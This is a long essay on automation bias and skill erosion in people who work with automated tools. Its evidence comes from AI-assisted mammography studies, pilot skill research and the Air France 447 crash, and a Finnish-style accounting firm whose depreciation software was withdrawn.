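Experience seems to protect readers best when the AI raises a false alarm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 ratings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Dratsch and colleagues saw a similar pattern with mammograms, where the least experienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high.

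AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which the gap between veterans and juniors was smaller. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, and his team had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and secretly shifted 30 per cent of the software's grades by one step. Readers who saw a shifted grade before deciding went along with it 36.1 per cent of the time. The least experienced did so 41.7 per cent of the time and the most experienced 30.0 per cent, but each group contained only two people, and the difference was 7 readings out of 60. Adding a heatmap of the areas that influenced the software halved the overall rate, to 17.8 per cent.

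In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises doctors to form their own reading before they open the AI's, and calls this the easiest protection available. His experiment gives that advice little support, because readers who judged an image before seeing the shifted grade still wrongly revised their judgement towards it in 33.9 per cent of cases.

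### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Long experience has protected readers much less when software misses a cancer than when it raises a false alarm, which at least gives them something to inspect. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the software.

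The same readers did better on normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 39 per cent of these with the software, up from 21 per cent without it. The software showed a suspicion score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured them.

Researchers had seen the same thing with an older generation of computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which American regulators approved for mammography in 1998. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers 60 cases with the output of a CAD tool. They picked the cases so that 30 were cancers and the tool had failed on 20 of those. The tool had put no marks on nine of the 20, and the readers' decisions about these nine were correct 21 per cent of the time. A second group of 19 readers, working without the tool, was right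 about them 46 per cent of the time.

Alberdi and colleagues added the unaided group only after seeing how badly the aided group had done, so they could not assign readers at random. The unaided group had fewer fully qualified radiologists, however, which should have made its results worse. Some of the cancers were also probably invisible on the film. Excluding the six that senior readers judged undetectable, readers detected 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers with the tool and 54 per cent without it.

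Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may search less thoroughly when the software marks nothing, or they may see something doubtful and take the missing mark as a sign that it is harmless. In the second case they are using a detection tool for diagnosis. Pesapane thinks reduced search explains Taib's result, because the readers' eyes settled on fewer points when the software had missed the cancer. But the rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 points a second, about 6 per cent, while detection nearly halved. The rate doesn't measure where they looked, so it can't rule out a poorer search, but dismissing a doubtful sign seems at least as likely.

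An experiment with 52 novices fits that reading. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, asked them to find clusters of tiny specks in synthetic images. When they knew the software would mark the image later, they searched less of it beforehand, but they were no more likely to miss targets the software left unmarked. Unlike radiologists, they had few doubtful signs to explain away.

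Computer advice may harm skilled readers more than others. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a trival in which 50 readers had each read 180 cases with and without computer-aided detection. The original analysis had found no significant effect on average. In the reanalysis, the 44 readers who were weakest at telling cancers from normal images detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers with the computer's help. The six best readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hardest cancers. The size of this loss is uncertain because the reanalysis was exploratory and the researchers drew the line between strong and weak readers after seeing the data.

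These results complicate the recognition premise. The NHS readers could find most of those cancers, since they had done so six weeks earlier, but they didn't use that ability when they had the software. This is automation bias rather than skill decay, and it could make even a fully skilled workforce fail. It may also be easier to fix than skill decay. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild warning that the software makes mistakes had no effect, but a stronger one reduced over-reliance.

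There is also some evidence for concealment. Alberdi's readers had all used the tool in an earlier trial, where it failed on about a third of the cancers. In Alberdi's study it failed on two thirds. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the share of cancers it failed on was unchanged. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. Pesapane describes automation bias as "invisible from the inside", unlike fatigue, which people notice.

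### Three readers and one prompt

A clinic might use several readers so that one can catch an error another misses. Suppose three readers each have an independent 46 per cent chance of noticing a given machine error, roughly the rate for the most experienced group in the Dratsch experiment. The chance that all three miss it is 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.54, or 16 per cent, so at least one notices it 84 per cent of the time. If each has only a 20 per cent chance, like the inexperienced group, at least one notices it 49 per cent of the time.

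This calculation assumes that the readers are independent, meaning that one reader missing an error doesn't change the chance that the next will miss it. Readers who see the same image with the same prompt are not independent, because whatever misled the first is likely to mislead the others. Suppose half of the machine's errors are obvious, so that each reader catches 82 per cent of them, and half are subtle, so that each catches 10 per cent. The average is still 46 per cent. Three readers would then catch over 99 per cent of the obvious errors but only 27 per cent of the subtle ones, or 63 per cent overall instead of 84.

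In practice, readers tend to miss the same cancers. Of the nine unmarked cancers in Alberdi's first group, one was caught by 16 of the 20 readers, but seven others were each missed by at least 18. For any of those seven, the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen readers had caught it was at most 28 per cent. It would have been 51 per cent if readers had the same average catch rate but missed cancers independently. Some cancers are hard for everyone to see, which explains part of this pattern, but the prompt also contributed. All 20 readers with the tool missed two particular cancers, while 6 of the 19 readers without it caught one of them and 4 caught the other.

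Having one reader work without the AI would restore some independence, provided that the other readers take her findings seriously. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, which used AI as a separate third reader beside two radiologists for about 55,000 women, doctors trusted the AI too little. According to the trade publication DOTmed, they recalled 14.2 per cent of women flagged by only one radiologist but 4.6 per cent of those flagged only by the AI, although the AI was identifying cancer at a higher rate.

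### Training new readers

If experience is part of the defence against wrong AI advice, software may give trainees some of that experience. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a randomised study in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to grade breast ultrasound images. Afterwards, those who had studied alone scored 38 on average, those who had trained with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, and those whom an expert had taught in person scored 54.

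That is evidence, though thin and from three small groups, against the idea that training with AI must lead to never-skilling. It does not show whether the residents would catch the software's mistakes. In an editorial on Taib's study, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna calls for particular care in preparing residents and for research on how automation bias affects learning.

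Pesapane wants courses to teach doctors to notice when a tool is failing in their own department. He suggests, among other things, writing a short note whenever the doctor and the software disagree, so that after a year the department has a record of where the tool goes wrong. This works only if doctors are able to reach a different conclusion from the software's.

### Counting the cancers that screening missed

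Breast screening also has an outcome check, the kind of evidence that most seriously challenges the recognition premise. Programmes can count interval cancers, which are found between screenings because a woman notices a lump or falls ill. These cancers come to light whether or not radiologists have kept their skills, so a programme that counts them can discover that its readings have got worse even if every reader trusts the software completely.

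The MASAI trial in Sweden counted interval cancers among nearly 106,000 women, whom researchers randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the standard practice of two radiologists reading every image (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, software assigned each image to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

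The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 per cent higher with AI, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just below that limit. The trial therefore makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely. It does not establish a reduction, because chance could easily produce the difference between 82 cases with AI and 93 without, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers. Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading work in the AI group, so matching the standard is a substantial achievement.

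The result counts against any claim that AI screening goes wrong unnoticed. But the check was large and slow. The first women joined in April 2021 and the result appeared in January 2026, after many Swedish regions had begun to adopt AI. A single clinic would struggle to run such a check. At the standard rate, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year can expect about 18 interval cancers from that year's group. If a faulty update raised the true rate by 20 per cent, the clinic would expect 21, but chance alone moves such a count by about four in either direction.

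The check also requires linking each woman's screening result to any later diagnosis, wherever she received it. MASAI also had a comparison group of women whose images two radiologists had read without AI. Once a country uses AI for everyone, it no longer has such a group, and analysts can only compare one period with another, as in the American colonoscopy records.

Even when a check finds a problem, it may change little. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that CAD was used on 5 per cent of American digital screening mammograms in 2003 and 83 per cent in 2012. In 2007, during that rise, a team led by Joshua Fenton reported that CAD produced more false positives and no significant gain in cancers found. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* describes a more favourable result the following year,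 so clinics had some reason to continue. Clear evidence came only after CAD was in use on most screening mammograms. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* summarises a later study of 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009, in which readers detected 85.3 per cent of cancers with CAD and 87.3 per cent without it.

Specialists chose interval cancers as the outcome. Kristina Lång, the breast radiologist who led MASAI, explains that these cancers matter because they tend to be more aggressive. A registry clerk can count them, but experts are needed to work out why the count has risen, since some were visible at screening and others grew afterwards. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, reviewers looked back at the earlier mammograms of 31 women with interval cancers and classed 11 as misses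 and 20 as showing only minimal signs.

Counting interval cancers also misses one possible harm of screening, the treatment of cancers that would never have troubled the woman. The MASAI percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, when they were harder to treat. Others might have been harmless, but a woman's record couldn't show this because doctors treated her. Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, but finding harmless cancers also raises that figure. Researchers would need to follow the same groups for longer to tell how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

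Few other kinds of work have an outcome as clear as a cancer diagnosis. People notice a missing contract clause only if the parties quarrel over what it would have covered, and most never do. A pupil whose essays improved because software wrote them may do badly at work ten years later, but nobody will trace that to a particular teacher or program. A ministry that acts on a poor policy analysis rarely learns what a better one would have led it to do. Planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, is still possible in these fields, but whoever plants them has to know what a serious error looks like.

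## Airline pilots, automated cockpits and Air France 447

Airlines have long tested pilots with planted faults, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for people who oversee AI agents. In a flight simulator, an instructor can stop an engine or make an altimeter read wrongly, then judge the pilots against an agreed correct response. Airliners have been able to fly most of a journey on autopilot for decades, so researchers have had time to study how mostly watching affects pilots.

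### What the cockpit systems took over

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) divides flying into two kinds of skill. Hand-eye skill means scanning the instruments and moving the controls to hold a course, height and speed. Cognitive skill means keeping track of where the aircraft is, remembering what has to happen next, and recognising when something is abnormal, such as a wrong instrument reading.

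Automation now covers much of both. The autopilot moves the flight controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight director calculates how to steer and shows this as crossbars, which a pilot can follow by hand when the autopilot is off. The flight management computer stores the route the pilots enter before departure, tracks the aircraft's position, switches to each new leg and feeds a map display. An alerting system monitors the instruments, announces failures and often recommends a remedy.

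Pilots still get practice because many airlines let them switch off some of the systems from time to time, and all crews are supposed to check the computer's work, for instance by estimating for themselves when to begin the descent. Of Casner's 16 pilots, 11 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the crossbars on, but only two at least sometimes flew with everything off. None ever navigated without the computer for practice.

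### Hand-flying and recent practice

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-cost airline. Each flew a simulator with one engine shut down and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. They had to follow a radio beam towards the runway in a crosswind, then abandon the landing and climb away because the cloud was too low. An examiner judged that 78 per cent flew to the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22 per cent were safe but noticeably weaker.

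All 66 pilots had just passed their annual licence check, so an airline that counted only passes would have missed the difference between the two groups. The check enforced a minimum standard, as intended, but it is a poor proxy for how well pilots fly.

Ebbatson found that total flying hours made no difference to any measure of performance, but pilots who had hand-flown more approaches in the previous month held a steadier speed. The correlation (-0.44) implies that recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in speed control. Years spent in older, less automated aircraft were related to how smoothly pilots moved the controls, but not to how accurately the aircraft flew.

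Some of this could be chance. Ebbatson tested 74 measures of performance and found 12 significant links with recent practice, when about four would be expected by chance. The speed result is among the strongest, though, and loss of speed control features in many accidents. A harder problem is that pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand. Good pilots may practise more because they enjoy it, and nervous ones may leave the autopilot on. Some pilots Ebbatson interviewed described a catch-22, in which switching off the automation risks an error today and leaving it on risks losing the skill.

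Researchers can use airline rosters to get around that problem, because long-haul pilots get few landings whether or not they like hand-flying. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann did this in *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly selected pilots at one European airline. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes the groups and the task in more detail.

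| Group | Average age | Average flight hours | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The pilots lost their autopilot and flight director about eight minutes before a simulated landing at Munich, in gusty wind and low cloud. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than the short-haul pilots, although they had more flying hours at each rank. A pilot's fleet predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did.

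However, the short-haul crews flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul crews flew the larger A340. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues assume that pilots can control them with similar precision, but they concede that they cannot fully separate the effect of the aircraft from the effect of practice.

Short-haul and long-haul pilots also tended to fly in different styles. On the vertical path, 78 per cent of short-haul results showed constant small corrections, compared with 57 per cent of long-haul results. More of the long-haul pilots let the aircraft settle slightly off the path, which takes less effort. The researchers had told everyone to fly as accurately as possible, so the difference is harder to explain as one of habit rather than ability.

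Pilots can more easily tell that their manual skill has declined than judge by how much. When Ebbatson asked pilots how flying highly automated aircraft had affected their manual skill, 77 per cent said it had got worse. Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) reports that US airline pilots fell below the standard for an airline licence on basic instrument flying, and that they had rated themselves more highly than their flying in the simulator justified.

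### Keeping track, and noticing a false instrument

Casner and colleagues tested both kinds of skill in the same pilots. Their 16 volunteers flew the Boeing 747-400 for US carriers and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. A co-pilot working for the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice, so each pilot had to do the thinking alone.

The pilots' hand-flying held up well. With the autopilot off, they missed more of their assigned speeds and heights during the arrival, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and they almost never left their course. The clearest lapse came during the climb away from an abandoned landing. With partial automation, where they followed the crossbars while the autothrottle handled the power, pilots strayed from their speed 12 times out of 32, compared with 2 out of 32 when they did everything themselves.

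The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight management computer. Nearly all of them could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but they lost track of the procedure. Four failed to descend to a height that they had read off the chart and said aloud. Four never set the final course, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three went below the minimum safe height. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a serious error of this kind.

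The researchers then planted three instrument faults, having secretly switched off the system that would normally announce them.

| Planted fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed more than 300 feet from their height |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
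| Every airspeed reading false | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close enough to a stall to set off the warning |

The recognition premise depends on this skill, and the result is mixed. Almost every pilot noticed an odd reading without help from the alerting system, but they often failed at the next step. In the first two cases, a correct instrument was available elsewhere in the cockpit, and around a third of the pilots did not look at it. All five who did not check the other altimeters later strayed from their altitude.

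The airspeed fault was harder because all the airspeed instruments were wrong. A pilot can still keep a safe speed by setting known combinations of nose angle and engine power, but 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half then sorted out the problem within two warnings, while the others set off between 4 and 13 warnings.

Casner and colleagues attribute the weaker cognitive skills to pilots' minds wandering while the computer flies. Every couple of minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time with full automation, and about 7 per cent of the time when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). On this account, whether pilots keep the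 skill depends on how closely they follow the computer's work.

That is plausible but not established. With 16 pilots the correlations are imprecise, and an inattentive person might do badly at both even if automation had not affected them. The Polish study compared endoscopists with their own earlier performance, but there is no such baseline for how Casner's pilots performed before they had a flight management computer. Casner's study therefore shows that the pilots were poor at certain tasks they no longer practised, and decay is the most likely reason.

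### How fast skills fade and how fast they return

Long before modern cockpits, researchers found that pilots' manual skills last longer than their thinking skills. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Those who had learned to control the aircraft well could still do so, but their memory for procedures, mental arithmetic and sense of position had deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues think today's rules reflect the same difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

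Mental skills do not always fade that quickly. In anaesthesia, Boet and colleagues (2011) found that people who learned a complex procedure in a single session on a realistic simulator retained it for at least a year. A fixed emergency procedure may be easier to retain than the ability to keep track of where an aircraft is and what should happen next, because that ability has no list of steps to remember.

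Relearning is usually quicker than first learning. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and timed himself learning them again. After a day he saved about a third of the original time, and after a month about a fifth. Pilots relearning to fly ought to save more, because flying is more meaningful than nonsense syllables and more heavily practised.

The pilot studies fit this, although none of them measured how quickly out-of-practice pilots recover. Ebbatson and *Flying the Needles* both found that a pilot's record of the past month predicted flying ability better than the record of the past decade. We would expect the opposite if the skill wore away slowly over a career and took years to rebuild. The finding suggests that a pilot who has not practised lately is likely to fly worse, but that a modest amount of practice could restore his ability.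 It is much weaker evidence about pilots who never learned to fly well by hand. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand-flying assumes thorough initial training, and that it may no longer hold if flight schools cut back.

### The last minutes of Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Around 2 a.m. Greenwich time, over the Atlantic, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge. The one in the right-hand seat was flying, which at that point meant supervising the autopilot at 35,000 feet.

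An airliner calculates its speed by comparing the pressure of the oncoming air, measured by small forward-facing tubes called pitot probes, with that of the still air around it. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes on Air France 447, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic engine control. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, though the aircraft had barely slowed. The pilot flying said "I have the controls", and as the aircraft rolled to the right he steered left and pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly twice.

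A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and stops producing enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. Within ten seconds of the co-pilots saying they had lost the speed readings, the pilot flying had raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft was climbing. His colleague told him several times to go down. He eased the nose forward, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

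The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three speed readings agreed, at 185 knots. By then the stall warning had restarted and was sounding continuously. The pilot flying set full power and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

The captain came back at about 2:11:42. Within seconds, the stall warning stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and its wings met the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees. Half a minute later, the pilot flying pushed the nose down a little. The speed readings became valid, and the stall warning started again. The aircraft was still stalled when it hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, killing everyone on board.

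### An alarm that stopped when things got worse

The A330's stall warning depends on sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the wing. These sensors are unreliable when little air flows past them, so the aircraft's computers ignore them when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. This works on almost every flight because an airliner moving that slowly is on the ground, where a stall warning would be false. The designers did not expect the measured speeds to fall that low seven miles up.

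In this stall, the air hit the probes at such a steep angle that the measured speeds fell below the minimum the stall warning needed to work, so the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the one action that could have saved the aircraft, raised the measured speed and set off the alarm again. A crew that trusted the alarm would have thought that lowering the nose caused a stall and raising it ended one.

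The stall warning failed outside its ordinary range, much as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law, although nobody was optimising it. Airspeed is a proxy for how close a wing is to stalling, which depends on the wing's angle to the air. The A330 did not show the pilots that angle, so they had to infer it from the airspeed, the pitch of the nose and the rate of descent.

It is uncertain how much the silence misled the crew when the stall warning stopped. The French investigators concluded that the crew never identified the approaching stall or recognised that the plane had stalled. The warning had already sounded for nearly a minute without the pilots responding correctly, so its confusing logic cannot be the whole explanation. The silence probably misled the captain more, because he entered the cockpit just as the warning stopped.

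### Deskilling, surprise, training and design

Haslbeck and colleagues, among other researchers on manual flying, cite Air France 447 as a case of skill lost through lack of practice. The pilot flying had little recent practice at landing. In the previous 30 days he had flown 61 hours but made one landing and two take-offs, below the long-haul average in the table above. But landing is a different task from steering by hand in thin air at 35,000 feet, where crews normally leave the autopilot on and an increase of about one and a half degrees in the wing's angle to the airflow is enough to set off a stall warning.

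The training records suggest a gap that routine airline flying could not have filled. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous year or so, but only the captain's record lists a stall exercise at high altitude, on an older aircraft. The co-pilots had done their stall training while learning to fly the A320, and for the co-pilot who was flying, it had concentrated on recognising and preventing an approaching stall. If he had never recovered an airliner from a full stall at altitude, he had no such skill to lose, which in this report's terms is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling, although automation had not replaced the training. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the crew's training met the regulator's standards.

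Surprise also mattered. The autopilot disconnected without warning, at night, in cloud and turbulence, as the aircraft started to roll. Casner's simulator pilots had it easier because they expected their flying to be tested. As a rough comparison, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning, which the Air France pilot failed to do. But half of the 16 still set off at least four warnings, so even calm pilots who expect a test can struggle with false airspeed.

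In normal conditions, the A330's computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the speed readings on Air France 447 disagreed, the computers switched to a mode without this protection. One of the co-pilots announced the change aloud, but a habit of pulling back without consequence may be hard to drop in seconds. The sticks at the two seats also move independently, so neither man could easily feel what the other was doing. At one point the second co-pilot took control without announcing it, and the first took it back almost at once, also without saying so.

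It would be wrong to blame the crash on only one of these causes. Better-practised pilots might have held the nose steady while they worked out what was happening, and the false readings would have passed within a minute. If the warning had kept sounding, the captain might have realized what was wrong. Lost skill is a plausible part of the explanation, but the evidence for it in this crew is weaker than the evidence for missing training and confusing design.

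Engineers had recognised before the crash that the speed reading could fail, but they had not treated the problem as urgent. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France knew about the weakness of the probes and that work to replace them had begun two days before the crash. The European regulator had reviewed earlier icing events and chosen not to make replacement compulsory.

### Practice as a remedy

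Bainbridge's suggestion of regular hands-on control has become official advice. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Since 2019 its rules have also required airlines to train pilots in a simulator to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. This training requirement is a direct response to Air France 447. Flying magazine reported that, after the crash, French investigators asked for better simulators, more realistic exercises and a review of how stall warnings behave at very low speeds.

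The case for practising is stronger than the evidence for any particular method. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three planted faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that such sessions cover a few familiar failures, so pilots learn how to respond to those but little about handling unfamiliar ones. The stall exercises could have the same problem if crews learn in advance what the simulator will do.

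Practice on real flights carries its own risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in England in good weather, whose crew decided to fly the approach by hand. They had not selected the right mode on the flight director, so it gave no command to descend. When they noticed, they switched it off and continued the approach. The pilot let the speed drop too far, and the tail struck the runway, causing substantial damage. An airline that wants its pilots to hand-fly more has to accept some extra risk on routine flights to reduce the risk on the rare flights when something goes wrong.

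What pilots practise also matters. Following a flight director's crossbars by hand exercises physical control, but the automation still determines where to steer, and Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. They suggest more practice at the cognitive tasks, some of it on ordinary computers, or training pilots to follow the automation more actively. They are unsure that the second is possible, because people find it hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails. *Flying the Needles* instead proposes rostering long-haul pilots to fly short-haul routes regularly, which depends less on willpower.

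The safety record is the strongest argument against this concern. Fatal airline accidents per flight are now a small fraction of what they were in the 1970s. Automation is one reason, along with better engines, ground-collision warnings and improved crew training. If pilots had lost a vital skill, one might expect the loss to show in the accident rate.

A good accident record cannot show whether pilots have kept the ability to take over from automation. As an invented example, suppose crews in older aircraft faced 100 emergencies per million flights and mishandled 1% of them, causing one crash. Automation then cuts the emergencies to ten, but crews have less practice and mishandle 3% of them. The crash rate falls to 0.3 per million flights, even though each emergency is three times as likely to end in a crash. Most passengers should still prefer the newer aircraft, because their overall risk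 is lower.

A crash is hard to overlook, and in that sense aviation has a far better outcome check than most work. The wreck of Air France 447 lay 3,900 metres down and took almost two years to find. Once searchers raised the flight recorder, investigators had its 1,300 separate measurements within days. These showed what the aircraft had done, but not why three qualified pilots had failed to see it. The investigators set up a new working group to study that question, which included a specialist in cognitive science, a doctor and several pilots.

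## An accounting team whose software was withdrawn

Most of the pilots Ebbatson questioned knew that their hand-flying had got worse. Under the concealment premise, people lose a skill without noticing, which is more worrying. This seems to have happened at a Northern European firm that *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes under the pseudonym AccComp. The firm had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units kept the books for other companies, including energy companies with a lot of expensive equipment.

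### What the software did

Companies spread the cost of buildings, vehicles and machinery over several years, which accountants call depreciation. An energy company that buys a turbine for €10 million might record a cost of €500,000 a year for 20 years in its own accounts, but deduct €2.5 million in the first year under tax law. Someone has to record the €2 million difference and track it until the two sets of figures match. In AccComp's country, the rules change often and come with little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work. A mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace to its source.

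In 2008 AccComp bought a specialised program for this. The accountants entered each asset's price and chose a depreciation method, and the program did the calculations and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. The maker updated the program whenever the law changed, and it supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Accountants had often had to deal with the tax office about errors and unclear entries, but after 2008 they hardly ever did.

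AccComp took some precautions. It appointed one accountant as the "key user", who went to outside training and passed the lessons on. The software also had a help key that showed how it had calculated a figure. But the other accountants did not have to attend the outside training and rarely pressed the help key. One of them, whom the researchers call Amy, recalled tuning out during the internal sessions because the software had already thought everything through.

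### What the accountants could no longer do

In 2015 managers decided to put all of the firm's accounting on a single platform for efficiency. The old program had not failed, and they did not realise how much it was doing. The new platform had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. Amy said the team had not known that the program did this, or that anyone needed to. They had forgotten that the step existed, as well as how to do it. Carol, who ran the unit and could do the work herself, asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the software's report.

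AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker, who traced the missing differences and produced correct reports in time to avoid sanctions. Meanwhile the accountants studied old client files and worked backwards from the program's spreadsheets to see how it had calculated each figure. They read its manual and the tax law, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals.

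By mid-2017, about two years after managers dropped the program, the team's skills were clearly improving. Amy and a colleague, Mary, had joined the department around the time the program arrived and never learned the finer points of the work. They spent those two years partly learning it for the first time, so this is a case of never-skilling as well as deskilling. Pilots can probably recover their hand-flying much faster, but they are refreshing a skill they once practised thoroughly. The team's recovery also depended on people outside it who still understood the work.

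### How good the evidence is

The researchers did 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020. They had set out to study how automation affects accountants' sense of their profession. In the first round, three experienced accountants said they were struggling without the software. The researchers went back to the people most affected, and avoided the phrase "skill erosion" until an interviewee raised the idea. They also interviewed the software's maker and an official of the national accounting association.

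Only four of the people they interviewed had lost the skill themselves, and no one had tested those four before, during or after the firm's use of the software. The account relies on memories of events up to 12 years earlier. The length of the automated period is also uncertain. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, puts it at over a decade, while the 2023 paper puts it at seven years.

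Some of the trouble has other explanations. Any firm that changes its accounting system can expect errors for a while, and AccComp lost its best-informed accountant at about the same time. But a new system doesn't explain why accountants who were legally responsible for the reports could not say where the figures came from.

We also can't tell how common this is. Firms rarely let researchers study such embarrassing problems, and a firm that never withdraws its software has no occasion to discover the problem. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues later showed their explanation to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who recognised the pattern, but the researchers had chosen these practitioners partly for their interest in skill erosion.

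### The loop, link by link

The explanation is based on the management writer Peter Senge's idea that a quick fix can weaken a lasting one. For example, a tired person who drinks coffee feels better and has less reason to sleep properly, so she needs more coffee. At AccComp, the lasting fix for the tiresome task of fixed-asset accounting was to get good at it, and the quick fix was the software.

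Relying on the program reduced people's attention, and the interviews support this link best. The accountants stopped following the steps of the calculation, keeping up with the law and checking the results. Mary said she had copied and pasted the program's answers to the tax office's questions. The program's help key may have made this worse, since the researchers argue that people rely more readily on a system when they know an explanation is available, even if they never look at it.

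Reduced attention then weakened the accountants' skill, and the loss became visible in 2015. The remaining link in the loop, from weaker skill back to greater reliance, has the least evidence. In principle, an accountant who is out of practice finds the manual work harder and relies on the software more. But the program had done nearly everything at the push of a button from the start, so reliance had little room to grow. After the change, the accountants pleaded with managers to automate the task on the new platform. This fits the loop, although skilled accountants might have asked for the same thing because the work is tedious.

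Managers had their own feedback loop, in which the software freed staff for other work, the unit's performance improved, and enforcing training therefore seemed pointless. John, the team leader, said that nobody had recognised the danger while the program was running. But the themes the researchers list from their interviews include people raising the possibility of skill erosion and nobody acting on it, so the loss may not have surprised everyone.

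Staff and managers didn't notice the problem because the tax reports were correct for seven years. A clean record with the tax office was a good proxy for accurate reports, so this was not the usual kind of proxy failure. But the record was a very poor proxy for the accountants' ability to produce or check a report, which nobody at the firm was measuring.

When the reports went wrong, the tax agency and the clients noticed by comparing records, before the accountants did. This counts against the recognition premise. Finding the cause and correcting the error took people who understood the accounting.

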